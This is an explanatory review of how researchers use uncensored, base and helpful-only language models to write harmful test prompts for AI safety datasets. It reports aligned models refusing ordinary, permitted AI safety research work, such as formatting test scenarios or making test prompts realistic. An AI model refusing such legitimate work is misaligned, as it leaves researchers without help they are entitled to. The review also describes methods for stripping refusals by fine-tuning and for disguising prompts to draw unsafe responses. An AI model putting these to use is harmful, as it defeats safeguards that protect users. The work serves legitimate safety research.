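# Uncensored language models as writers of harmful test prompts: realism, edge cases and release

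## Why safety research needs harmful prompts, and why safe models are poor at writing them

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to a written request called a prompt. Some people send prompts that ask for help with fraud or violence, and developers want to know beforehand how their models will respond. To find out, and to change the responses they dislike, they need harmful prompts, often thousands of their own. A collection of such prompts, sometimes with responses attached, is called a safety dataset. The model the prompts are meant to test is the target model, and a model that writes the prompts is the generator.

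To build a chatbot, developers first train a model on a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which only predicts how a text continues. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples to push its behaviour in a particular direction. Some of those examples pair a harmful request with a response that declines it, and after enough of them the model also declines similar requests that were not in its training. This behaviour is called refusal, and a model trained to refuse, among other things, is called an aligned model.

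Aligned models are the best writers available, but they have learned to avoid harmful subjects. Some researchers therefore get their test prompts from an uncensored model, which either never learned to refuse or has had its refusals trained away.

### What the prompts are for

The most straightforward use of harmful prompts is testing. A researcher sends each prompt to the target model, and a person or another model judges whether the response is harmful. The attack success rate is the share of prompts that draw a harmful response, so 50 harmful responses to 1,000 prompts is a rate of 5%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports the opposite figure, the share of harmful prompts that got no help. Across prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, it was 94.67% for the model on its own and 99.53% on the company's consumer website, which adds safety instructions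 to every conversation. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so a test also needs harmless prompts. Anthropic ran a matching set of these on sensitive subjects, and the model on its own refused none of them.

An attack success rate depends on the prompts as much as on the model. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, warn that the rate can change from one run to the next and that off-topic prompts make it misleading, so a test of a bank's chatbot needs prompts about banking. Judging the responses is also unreliable. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse datasets for red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Some described responses that opened with a refusal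 and then gave the harmful answer. Others had seen instructions that looked dangerous but were pure fiction, and did not know whether to count them.

Training a model to refuse well takes more than harmful prompts, which on their own can teach it to refuse anything that resembles them. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), a paper on teaching a model to refuse one chosen group of harms, combines prompts from that group with harmless prompts from outside it, and adds pairs that fall on either side of the line between what the model should refuse and what it should answer. A question about which cleaning products one must never mix is close to that line, because a careful parent and a poisoner might ask it in nearly the same words.

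Writing the harmless half of such a pair takes work. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026), one model rewrites a prompt to look riskier, and the result is given to a safety-trained model. If that model answers, the first model rewrites the prompt again to make it more alarming. If it refuses, a stronger model judges whether the prompt has become actually harmful, and if so, the first model tones it down. The result is a harmless prompt that a safe model wrongly refuses. Another model then writes a good answer to it, and the prompt and answer become a training example.

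The remaining use of harmful prompts is to train a guard model, a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. The classifier needs labelled examples of both kinds, and unsafe ones are scarce. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026), a study of hate-speech classifiers, describes training data in which neutral text far outnumbers toxic text, so the classifier fits the majority and does badly on new material. Variety matters too, and *ToxiLab* (2024) treats diverse, high-quality examples as the foundation of any content moderation model. A guard model's mistakes can also affect other datasets, because researchers use guard models to choose prompts for them. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues kept only prompts that a moderation service had flagged and that drew responses classed as unsafe by Llama Guard, a widely used guard model, so a harm that neither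 tool recognises would never enter the dataset.

All of these uses draw on adversarial prompts, which are written to bring out unsafe behaviour. Some name the harm openly. Others disguise it, as fiction or a routine office task, for instance, or spread it over a conversation so that no single message looks bad. In the influence-operations tests that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5.1, simulated users reveal their deceptive purpose gradually, and some tasks look like ordinary work such as debugging code or editing copy. Most research is simpler. Of the 22 interviewees, 19 worked only with single messages.

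Testing needs only a list of prompts, but refusal training also needs responses, because the model has to learn what to write in place of the harmful answer. *Aurora-M* (2024), which describes an open multilingual model, started from attacks that crowd workers had written, removed by hand those outside its high-risk categories, and added others made from templates. GPT-4 then wrote safe responses. To avoid stock apologies, which make a model less helpful when it is trained on them, the developers had their own model expand GPT-4's responses into fuller ones.

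### Where the prompts come from

Prompts have three main sources: people whom researchers recruit to attack a model, real users, and other models.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) is the best-known early example of collecting harmful prompts from people. Crowd workers talked to an AI assistant to try to make it produce harmful text, and the resulting dataset was about ten times the size of a similar one then available. One interviewee, who mixes human and model-written prompts, called the human ones more nuanced and sophisticated. They are also slow and expensive to produce, especially when experts write them. Trajectory Labs, a firm that attacked Fable 5.1's safeguards under contract to Anthropic, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on a single subject, the exploitation of publicly documented software flaws. Competitions bring in far more prompts, but somebody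 has to read the results. One contest organiser told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues of more than two million chats, too many for any team of hired readers. Coverage also depends on who takes part. Most red-teaming datasets are in English and come from institutions in richer countries, so harms that show up in other languages or legal systems get little attention.

In-the-wild prompts come from real users' conversations with a model, so they reflect real wording and motives, and researchers don't need to pay attackers to write them. One team among the interviewees began with an online forum where anonymous users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. But researchers can't choose what these prompts cover, and the prompts won't include attacks that nobody has tried yet. Researchers also have to search for the hostile prompts, because most conversations are harmless, and the company that runs the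 chatbot holds nearly all of the conversations.

The cheapest source of harmful prompts is another language model. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) is an early example of this approach. A generator can write about any harm on the researcher's list, so a rare category can get as many prompts as a common one. The interviewee who preferred human-written prompts for their nuance used model-written ones for this breadth. The usual weakness of model-written prompts is that they are too similar to one another.

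Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing datasets instead of collecting new prompts, so they inherited the categories and repetition in those datasets. One complained that BeaverTails, a popular set of harmful questions, contains many rewordings of the same few acts. Another made a similar complaint about AdvBench, a standard set of 500 items. Researchers therefore want new prompts, and a model seems the obvious way to get them.

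### What refusal training does to a generator

A researcher testing a bank's chatbot might ask the strongest available aligned model to write 500 requests of the kind a fraudster would send. The model may refuse, because the researcher's request is full of material it was trained to refuse. It cannot check who is asking, and a real fraudster could give the same explanation word for word. Some of these refusals are therefore the training working as intended, and no refinement of the training will remove them all without letting some misuse through.

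Anthropic measured a broader version of the problem before it released Claude Opus 4.6. Its Claude 4.5 models had refused around 60% of a set of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, and the new model refused 14%. Anthropic attributed the refusals to the models relying too heavily on phrasing common in attempted misuse, such as a user justifying the work in advance. In one case, Opus 4.6 declined to help make test prompts more realistic because it considered disguising a test deceptive. Internal signals linked to harmful and deceptive content were active while the model was still reading the request, which suggests that it had misread the task and was not making excuses. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, a small experiment posted on a web forum, fits this explanation. It found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old models, refused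 more often to rewrite 100 harmful queries as harmless ones when the request included the words “for AI safety research”.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also had models refuse to help with its safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to help format text because the text described their test scenarios. In their simulated research tasks, Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused often, while GPT-5 did not. UK AISI's later *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* records near-zero refusals of safety research tasks by Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. So outright refusal varies by developer and can fall fast once a developer works on it. But these results cover many kinds of research help. Writing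 harmful prompts is much closer to what refusal training targets, so refusals may well last longer there.

Even a low refusal rate can damage a dataset if the refusals cluster by subject. If a generator refuses one request in twenty, and all those requests concern the same two subjects, the dataset will have a gap in those subjects, which probably involve the worst harms. *Safety for Whom?* addresses a related problem in a method where a model produces its own training examples. The usual practice is to drop every prompt on which the model fails, which leaves a gap in coverage. The paper's method repairs the failures instead.

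An aligned generator can also fail by complying but writing something useless. Li and colleagues describe aligned models that, when asked for toxic text, give "overly sanitized or generic responses". They base this claim on earlier work and did not set out to measure it, but they built their system around it, with a language model that supplies only the neutral text and an older kind of network that writes the toxic text. In a safety dataset, the equivalent is a request so openly malicious that every aligned model refuses it, which makes the target model look safer than it is, or one so softened that it has nothing harmful left to test.

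*The Safety Operator* (2026) shows how much wording matters for harmless prompts. Those that stated a protective purpose were almost never refused, while those that shared sensitive keywords with a harmful counterpart and left the purpose ambiguous were refused about 18–20% of the time. A generator that habitually states a protective purpose would therefore produce a test on which every model looks good.

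The evidence is firmer that model-written toxic text lacks variety, though it does not show that refusal training is the cause. *So let's replace this phrase with insult* (2025) compared systems that learn to rewrite toxic text politely, some trained on human examples and some on examples from language models. Those trained on human examples performed best. The human examples contained 390 different insults, more than any other set, whereas one model, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word more than 15,000 times. Because the comparison is between people and models, the lack of variety could be common to language models in general, in which case an uncensored generator would share it.

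Aligned models do write harmful prompts when researchers set up the task carefully. For *The Safety Operator*, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 pairs of a harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart. The prompts are blunt commands of 12 to 14 words because the researchers specified that. For *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), GPT-4 and Gemini produced 100 requests per category. They were told to leave out disclaimers and moral framing, which suggests they might otherwise have included them. Anthropic has Opus 4.6 play the user in its multi-turn tests, following a persona and tactics that the company's policy experts specify.

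Anthropic ran its automated attacks on Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards with a helpful-only model, an internal model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. Researchers outside the large developers seldom have one, and the nearest substitute is an uncensored model. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) used an uncensored model to write 100 questions for each of ten categories of forbidden content, with no need to trick it into complying.

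Removing a model's refusals fixes the first failure almost by definition, but it is much less clear that it fixes the second. A model that will write anything may still repeat itself or write prompts that no real user would send, and both the model and its output can do harm outside the laboratory. What does a researcher gain and lose by removing the generator's refusals?

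## What an uncensored generator is, and how its output becomes a dataset

Researchers have four ways to get a generator that does not refuse. They can use a base model, download an existing uncensored model, tune a model to write harmful prompts or, inside a large AI company, use a helpful-only model. Each kind is trained on different text, so the choice affects what the model writes as well as whether it complies.

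### Four kinds of generator

A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so it has no refusals to remove, but it hasn't been trained to follow instructions either. If a researcher asks it for a harmful question, it may carry on with more instructions or drift to another subject. The usual remedy is to give it several examples and let it continue the pattern. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a study of models that pass safety tests but turn harmful after one small update on harmless data. To get the harmful answers their experiment needed, they wrote some unsafe examples by hand, had a base model answer existing prompts in the same way, and kept 1,000 answers that Llama Guard classed as unsafe. The same method should also work for writing prompts, but the study didn't try that.

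The best-known public uncensored models are probably the Dolphin family. Hartford's *Dolphin* describes the dataset behind the first of them, which held about 1 million answers by GPT-4 and 3.5 million by GPT-3.5. Before training, Hartford's team deleted refusals, evasions and anything it considered biased. The remaining data contains no examples of declining, but it still contains millions of examples of how GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both aligned models, write. A model tuned on it may therefore comply with nearly everything and still produce the generic text that makes aligned models poor at writing harmful test prompts.

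A model described as "uncensored" may also still add warnings or soften harmful text. In *Model is not uncensored*, a discussion thread about a Dolphin model, a user complained that the model still added warnings about breaking the law. The reply was that "uncensored" means only that the tuning data contains no refusals, and that the base model keeps its own biases. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* reports a small test of something similar, in which uncensored models rewrote 200 harmful posts from the web forum 4chan, all of which OpenAI's moderation service had flagged. The service flagged 184 of the rewritten posts. The other 16 either had become milder or were still harmful and the service missed them.

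Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues (2024), in *Multitask Mayhem*, used unmodified Dolphin models. They had found that safety training worked much better on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o-mini complied with none of their requests to write harmful text, but with 91.8% of their requests to translate it. Most safety datasets covered only requests to write text, so the researchers built one of 2,020 prompts that also covered code, translation and classification. For the classification prompts, they gave a Dolphin model 18 handwritten examples and had it write more for each category of harm. For translation, they had another Dolphin model answer harmful prompts from older datasets, then translated the answers with Google Translate. An uncensored model is especially useful for translation prompts because a request to translate a harmful passage has to include the passage, so the generator must write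 the harmful content itself and not just a question about it.

Uncensored models also differ in their tuning data. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of how criminals use such models, distinguishes tuning on harmful content from tuning on data without refusals. Dolphin belongs to the second group. A model in the first group has been trained to produce harmful text, which might make its prompts more varied or limit them to what its training examples covered. The study also describes a newer and cheaper technique that edits a model directly, without further training.

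Researchers who want more control tune a model themselves, using examples chosen for the task. The two main cases are SALAD-Bench and S-Eval, described below.

A helpful-only model is usually the most capable of the four, because the developer can make one from its best model. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a helpful-only version of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed safety-related requests and refusals from the data it normally uses to turn a base model into an assistant. After training on the remaining data, it trained the model further with a reward model, which scores responses, so that answering every request earned a high score. The resulting model was not malicious in general. On questions designed to reveal harmful tendencies, 7% of its answers counted as misaligned, and these fell into a few narrow areas, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable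 user. Anthropic has also used helpful-only models as generators, for instance in building its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen its models' inputs and outputs.

The alternative to all four is to keep an aligned model unchanged and adjust only the request. The researcher explains the task, supplies examples or source material, and specifies the style. This gives access to the strongest models on the market, but the refusals remain, as do any other effects of safety training on the model's writing.

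### Two generators tuned for the job

Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *SALAD-Bench*, wanted a large set of harmful questions spread evenly over many kinds of harm. They expected OpenAI's GPT models to resist writing it, so they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 500 harmful questions with answers. They then asked the tuned model, one category of harm at a time, for varied and detailed questions about methods and tools, and ruled out questions about causes. Excluding causes removes many borderline questions, such as why people join extremist groups.

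The tuned model supplied 15,433 of the 21,318 questions in the base set, or 72%. The rest came from eight public datasets, mostly from human-written data published by Anthropic. Only 129 questions came from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot. The tuned model also wrote the unsafe options for about 4,000 multiple-choice questions, while GPT-4 wrote the safe options.

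For *S-EVAL*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) started with Qwen-14B-Chat, an open model from Alibaba. Experts wrote a small number of prompts for each risk on a long list. The researchers then trained the model on examples that paired a risk's definition with a prompt that fit it. To cover a new risk, a researcher writes a definition and gives it to the model, without retraining it. This was a large part of the appeal, since handwritten test sets go out of date as models improve and new threats appear.

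Li, Dong and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 that had been trained to answer harmful questions, and they relied on its general ability to write them. S-Eval's generator, a version of Qwen-14B-Chat, differs from an ordinary model in two ways, because it no longer refuses and has also been trained to write harmful prompts. Yuan and colleagues found that it produced far more usable prompts than GPT-4 or the original Qwen-14B-Chat, but some of that advantage must come from the training in writing them.

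S-Eval contains 220,000 test cases. The generator and filters produced 20,000 plain prompts, half in Chinese and half in English, and the generator then rewrote each one in ten disguised forms. The Chinese and English prompts appear to match, which would mean the dataset holds about 10,000 different requests. The project's page, IS2Lab's *S-Eval* (2024), shows that the team started with 2,000 plain prompts in May 2024 and released the full dataset by October. As a precaution, the released version mixes only a few high-risk prompts with lower-risk ones, so it is probably milder than what the generator could have produced.

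### What later datasets do instead

Several datasets from 2026 use aligned models and rely on carefully written instructions. *ExpGuard* (2026), which trains a guard model for specialised fields, used GPT-4o to write harmful prompts around a list of technical terms. GPT-4o refused at first, and the researchers describe a change to their instructions as essential. For the harmful answers they used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, an aligned model from 2023 that in effect served as an uncensored one, because older models comply more readily.

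Refusals were a smaller problem for *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish. GPT-5-chat wrote 340 prompts about crime and 272 about sexual content, and many of the sexual prompts concerned child abuse or trafficking. The researchers discarded 12 refusals, which is few for such a subject. All 12 were in the sexual category, which fits the worry that refusals are most common where the harm is worst. The prompts were short and were meant to teach the classifier to recognize harmful instructions, so they didn't need to contain anything a criminal could use.

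Other teams give the model source material. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the candidate questions for *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), a test of models that look up documents before answering, and each question had to be answerable from a Wikipedia article. The model behind *SSP-Bench* (2026) was given older red-teaming prompts and reports of real AI incidents, and was told to write new prompts about the same harms. These had to be one to three sentences long, on the grounds that real users write briefly. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which is about training models to be safe in many languages, provides the most source material. It has the open model Gemma 4 adapt 2,500 harmful prompts from an existing dataset, so the generator never has to come up with a harmful idea.

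Source material makes prompts easier to generate but limits what they can cover. A question with an answer in Wikipedia can't be about a method that Wikipedia leaves out, and prompts adapted from an older dataset have the same gaps as that dataset.

### From a list of harms to a pile of prompts

With any generator, the work starts with a taxonomy, a list of harms arranged from broad to narrow. SALAD-Bench has 6 broad domains divided into 16 tasks and 66 categories. S-Eval has 8 dimensions, 25 categories and, at the finest level of each branch, 102 risks. The researcher then asks the generator for prompts on one entry at a time, because a model asked only for "harmful questions" would probably return mostly the same few crimes.

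The taxonomy also limits what the dataset covers, since a harm with no entry gets prompts only by accident. *RAG-Safety-Bench* took its list from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, but dropped privacy and several other categories because they didn't suit questions based on Wikipedia. Dataset builders also choose how many prompts each category gets. Li, Dong and colleagues gave every category in SALAD-Bench at least 200 questions. In each language, S-Eval has 674 plain prompts about commercial secrets and 207 about violent terrorism, so an average score over the whole dataset gives commercial secrets about three times the weight of terrorism. These numbers aren't based on how often people make such requests or how much damage they could do.

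*BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety test, splits the work into more steps. Its researchers wrote explicit safety rules and had models produce several candidate prompts that would break each rule. An automatic scorer rated the candidates. For each resulting unsafe prompt, a model also wrote a safe counterpart on the same topic with the intent reversed.

### Removing near-duplicates

Generators produce near-duplicate prompts, so the next step is to find them. Most methods use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing every pair of prompts is slow, since even the 21,318 questions that ended up in SALAD-Bench form about 227 million pairs. Li, Dong and colleagues therefore used locality-sensitive hashing, which groups similar embeddings so that the computer only has to compare prompts within a group.

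Yuan and colleagues calculated a similarity score for each pair of prompts within a subcategory:

S = 0.2 × semantic similarity + 0.8 × edit similarity

Semantic similarity compares the embeddings of two prompts, and a score near 1 means the prompts have nearly the same meaning. Edit similarity compares their spelling. If S is above 0.55, the prompts count as duplicates.

The paper calls the second term the Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. "Cat" and "cart" have a distance of 1. The rule can't work with a distance, because distance goes up as texts become less alike. Two identical prompts would have a distance of 0 and a score of 0.2, so both would stay. Changing a single letter would add 0.8 to the score and push the pair over the limit. The second term must be a similarity from 0 to 1, for instance 1 minus the distance divided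 by the length of the longer text.

If two prompts have a semantic similarity of 0.90 and an edit similarity of 0.40, their score is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50, and the filter keeps both. If their edit similarity is 0.50 instead, the score is 0.18 + 0.40 = 0.58, and the filter removes one of them, even though their meanings are no closer than before.

With these weights, the filter keeps two prompts that mean exactly the same thing if their edit similarity is below about 0.44, which a thorough rewording can easily achieve. It can also treat different prompts as duplicates when only one word changes, even though in a safety dataset that word can mean a different weapon or victim. For example, "How do I store bleach safely at home?" and "How do I store petrol safely at home?" differ by six characters out of 37, for an edit similarity of 0.84. That alone contributes 0.67 to the score, so the filter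 would treat the questions as duplicates even if their semantic similarity were zero.

The filter also misses repeats across subcategories, because it only compares prompts within the same one. S-Eval lists "fraud" under property crimes and "financial fraud" under economic crimes, and the same question could appear under both. Passing the filter is therefore weak evidence of diversity, though this doesn't show that S-Eval is full of repetition. A researcher who cared mostly about meaning would reverse the filter's weights.

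### Removing harmless prompts

An uncensored generator will write anything, including harmless questions. A question about the history of bank robbery doesn't test whether a model helps robbers, so counting a safe response to it would inflate the model's safety score.

One way to find such prompts is to look at the prompt alone. Li, Dong and colleagues scored each question with a reward model trained on people's judgements of harm, and kept the questions above a threshold. The dataset therefore depends on how that model measures harm, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

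Yuan and colleagues sent each plain prompt to several models, which they call victims, and had a judge rate every response from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). They kept the prompt if its average score was below 0.95. If three victims' responses score 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97, the average is 0.98 and they discard the prompt. One unsafe response is enough to keep it, because if the last response scores 0.10 instead, the average falls to 0.69.

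A response may be safe because the prompt is harmless or because the model refused a dangerous request, and the filter treats the two cases alike. If a prompt asks openly for help with a serious crime and all the victim models refuse, the average is close to 1, and the filter discards the prompt along with the harmless ones. The remaining prompts are concentrated where the victim models are weak. A new model with the same weaknesses will look worse than it is, and if a new model fails only on requests that the victim models handled well, the test may miss the failure.

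This filtering affects one of the main claims for S-Eval, that it reflects safety better than older datasets. Yuan and colleagues base the claim on a comparison with four of those datasets, in which every model had a lower safety score on S-Eval. GPT-4-Turbo responded safely to 97.5% of AdvBench but only 60% of S-Eval's English prompts. But the filter had removed prompts that the victim models handled safely, which would lower most models' scores whatever the quality of the generator. There is a reasonable defence of the practice, because a test that every model passes cannot rank them, and the researchers propose switching to safer victim models as models improve. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models but unreliable as estimates of how often a model gives harmful help.

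The judge also makes errors. S-Eval's judge was another version of Qwen-14B-Chat, the model behind the generator. On a test set of answers by a smaller Qwen model, it caught 84% of the unsafe English answers, compared with 48% for GPT-4-Turbo. Each miss still raises a prompt's average and makes the filter more likely to drop the prompt. If the generator and judge share a weakness because they started from the same model, the filter will probably not reveal it. *How I Aligned Your Model* avoids this by taking its generator and judges from different model families. Even so, an early version of its judge sometimes described a prompt as harmful in its reasoning and then gave the opposite verdict. This mistake, rather than any problem with the prompts, caused most of the early rejections. The researchers fixed it by asking for a separate yes or no on each criterion and combining the answers with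 ordinary code.

### Labels and disguises

Each prompt needs a category label so that researchers can see where a model is weak. Li, Dong and colleagues already had a category for each question their generator wrote, but the public datasets used different lists of categories, so they had three open models assign the labels and accepted a label only when all three agreed. Two of the models came from the same company, Mistral, which makes agreement among the three less reassuring than it would be among unrelated models. *BabelSafe* also uses several models, but keeps a prompt only if a majority agree on its label. Both rules make the labels more reliable, but the prompts they discard are likely to include many borderline cases.

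SALAD-Bench reports that its labels matched human labels in 94.3% of cases. The main text mentions three human annotators, but the appendix says that four of the paper's own authors checked 458 questions and discussed their disagreements until they agreed. They also judged 96.7% of the questions to be unsafe, which leaves about 15 harmless ones in the sample and would mean roughly 700 in the full base set. The overall quality seems good, but with only about seven questions per category, the check could easily have missed a category full of wrong labels.

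The last step is to rewrite plain prompts in disguised forms. S-Eval's generator learned to do this from examples of ten known techniques. Its output was sometimes meaningless, so another model looked for failures and the generator tried again. Disguises can also mislead the judge, so Yuan and colleagues gave the judge the target model's response together with the original plain prompt.

Li, Dong and colleagues selected their disguised prompts far more strictly. They first sent the plain questions to all their chosen models and counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". They kept about 4,000 questions that relatively few models refused. The phrase search was crude, since the list included words like "illegal", which can appear in a compliant answer. When they later compared ways of judging whether answers were safe, keyword matching scored 0.058 on a scale where 1 is perfect,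 while the judge they had trained scored 0.818. Rewriting the questions in many ways gave them about 240,000 candidates. They sent these to the models again and kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe responses, about one in 48.

Constructing prompts this way can greatly affect a model's score. The automated methods that produced many of the disguises used Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, as the model to attack. On the plain questions, 96.5% of its responses were safe, close to the 96.8% for the 13B version and 96.2% for the 70B. On the disguised prompts, it scored 18.2%, while the larger versions scored 65.7% and 66.2%. Li, Dong and colleagues mark the 18.2% as unsuitable for comparison. They give no such warning for the other models, although they had picked the 5,000 prompts to draw unsafe responses from as many of their chosen models as possible.

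## What removing refusals changes: refusal, yield and quality compared

The case for uncensored generators rests on three claims:

- Aligned models refuse to write many harmful prompts.
- The prompts they do write are too weak or too similar to be useful.
- Fine-tuning a model so that it stops refusing solves both problems.

A model's refusal rate doesn't necessarily show how well it writes test prompts. It might refuse most requests but write well when it complies, or comply every time and write badly.

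### Three generators on the same task

While building S-Eval, Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-4, the original Qwen-14B-Chat, and their own generator, the tuned version of Qwen. They sent each model 1,000 requests for test prompts in one category, crimes and illegal activities. All three models had the same settings, and the same filters removed near-duplicates and harmless prompts from their output.

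The researchers measured the percentage of requests each model refused and the percentage that produced a usable prompt, called the yield. Dividing 100 by the yield gives the average number of requests per usable prompt. They then sent the usable prompts to five target models and had a judge rate the responses. The safety score is the percentage of safe responses, averaged over the five targets, so a lower score means the prompts drew more harmful responses.

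| Generator | Refused | Yield | Requests per usable prompt | Targets' safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80% | 12.3% | 8.1 | 75.12 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat, untuned | 0% | 19.0% | 5.3 | 71.89 |
| Qwen-14B-Chat, tuned | 0% | 82.8% | 1.2 | 63.10 |

A researcher who wanted 10,000 usable prompts would need about 81,000 requests to GPT-4, 53,000 to the untuned Qwen or 12,000 to the tuned one. Requests are cheap, so even 81,000 may be affordable. But if GPT-4's refusals cluster on certain crimes, more requests won't supply the missing prompts about those crimes.

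GPT-4's result supports the claim that aligned models refuse, but the result for the untuned Qwen-14B-Chat, which is also aligned, goes against it. Qwen wrote harmful questions whenever the researchers asked. Yet when they tested it as a target, it responded safely to 99.8% of the English prompts in AdvBench and to 69% of S-Eval's own English prompts about crime. Training a model not to answer harmful questions doesn't automatically stop it from writing them. GPT-4o-mini similarly translated harmful text that it would not write.

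### Good writers that refuse and poor writers that comply

Yield depends on whether the model writes a prompt at all and on whether that prompt survives the filters:

yield = (1 − refusal rate) × usable share of the prompts written

GPT-4 wrote prompts for 20% of the requests and had a yield of 12.3%, so 61.5% of the prompts it wrote were usable (12.3 ÷ 20). The untuned Qwen refused nothing, so its usable share equals its yield, 19%. GPT-4's prompts were therefore about three times as likely to be usable as Qwen's, even though its yield was lower.

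Removing only GPT-4's refusals would cut the requests it needs per usable prompt from 8.1 to 1.6, if 61.5% of its prompts remained usable. That is close to the tuned Qwen's 1.2. Doing the same to the untuned Qwen would have achieved nothing, since it never refused on this task. Removing refusals therefore helps most with a capable model that refuses often. This favours large AI companies, which have helpful-only models.

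The 61.5% is only a rough guide, because GPT-4 answered only a fifth of the requests, and those may not be representative. If it refused the most serious ones, the prompts it did write were milder and more likely to fail the filter for harmless prompts, which would make the figure too low. But the figure could also be too high, because GPT-4 wrote only about 200 prompts, against 1,000 for each of the others, and larger batches contain more near-duplicates. In *ToxiLab*, with one set of instructions, 5.9% of about 1,450 hateful texts were duplicates, and in a run of about 2,900 the rate was 13.3%. Without refusals, GPT-4 would have written five times as many prompts and probably lost a larger share of them as duplicates. Yuan and colleagues don't say how many prompts each filter removed, so it's unclear whether the untuned Qwen mostly repeated itself or mostly wrote harmless questions.

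GPT-4's safety score comes from 123 prompts and the untuned Qwen's from 190, so the three-point difference between them could easily be chance. The tuned model scored almost nine points lower than the untuned one, on 828 prompts, and that difference is probably real. But because of the way S-Eval filters out harmless prompts, a generator whose prompts draw harmful responses will tend to have both a higher yield and a lower safety score, so the tuned model's lower score isn't evidence of quality separate from its yield.

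A low safety score also doesn't show whether the prompts resemble those a criminal would send. The researchers compared generators by their prompts' effect on target models and did not have anyone rate the prompts for realism.

### Removing refusals and teaching the task

Tuning raised Qwen's yield from 19% to 82.8%. Fewer refusals can't explain this, because the untuned model refused nothing. Safety training may also have made the model's writing bland, and tuning may have reversed that. Alternatively, tuning may have taught the model how to write good test prompts.

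Yuan and colleagues tuned the model both to break its safety training and to teach it the task. Experts with years of experience in content review wrote the training examples. Some examples were based on risk definitions, and others paired a prompt with background facts about the risk, collected from the web. In a third kind, an expert had rewritten a harmful prompt to make its purpose less obvious, which gave the model direct practice at lowering a target's safety score. The tuning also trained the model on the format of the requests, which was new to GPT-4 and the untuned Qwen.

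A proper test would vary the two changes separately. S-Eval provides yields for two of the four combinations:

| | Not trained to write test prompts | Trained on experts' examples |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals kept | 19.0% (untuned Qwen) | not tested |
| Refusals removed | not tested | 82.8% (tuned Qwen) |

A researcher could fill the lower left cell by tuning the model on ordinary harmless conversations that contain no refusals, as the makers of the Dolphin models did, and showing it no harmful prompts. The upper right cell is harder to fill because the model would have to learn from the experts' examples while still refusing harmful requests from ordinary users, and training on harmful material tends to make a model refuse less. Mixing in many examples of refusal might prevent this.

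The experiment should start from a model that refuses often, because Qwen never refused and so had no refusals to remove. Each version should write the same number of prompts, so that versions that refuse less aren't penalised for producing more duplicates. The experiment should report refusals, duplicates and harmless prompts separately, and use different models for filtering and for the final test. People should rate the prompts without knowing which version wrote them.

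With little extra work, the researcher could add a useful fifth condition that leaves the aligned model unchanged and puts the experts' examples in the request. If that worked nearly as well as tuning, most of the benefit would come from the examples, and nobody would need an uncensored model to get it. A company that already has aligned and helpful-only versions of one model could run the left column and this condition without training anything.

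### The same question for toxic text

*ToxiLab*, by researchers at Microsoft, Columbia University and Tsinghua University, compares prompting with fine-tuning in more detail. Its models write toxic text, such as hateful comments, for training classifiers. They do not write requests to a chatbot. The results therefore apply only loosely to safety prompts, because a model that writes insults well may be bad at inventing questions a fraudster would ask.

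The researchers first prompted six families of open models, giving each a role, a list of requirements and some examples. Success depended heavily on the subject. Every model produced valid examples about political figures at least half the time. For hate speech, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B succeeded at least 85% of the time, Falcon-7B succeeded at most 30% of the time, and Gemma-7B refused outright. Bloom-7B and both Llama models succeeded at most 10% of the time on hate speech, although the larger Llama model had succeeded at least 85% of the time on political figures.

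This is good evidence that an average refusal rate can hide a nearly complete gap in one category. S-Eval's 80% may also be specific to crime. A low success rate isn't always due to refusal. The paper attributes the failures of Gemma and Bloom to safety training, but Bloom is a base model, so it may have followed instructions badly. The study used GPT-4 as its baseline for quality but gives no success rate for it.

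The researchers then tuned the two most successful models, Mistral and Vicuna, on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples that people had labelled, and reported results for Mistral. Mistral was already writing hate speech at least 85% of the time, so it had few refusals left to remove. Yuan and colleagues had also tuned a model that already complied. Both studies therefore show how training on examples affects a model that already complies, not what happens when a model that refuses stops refusing.

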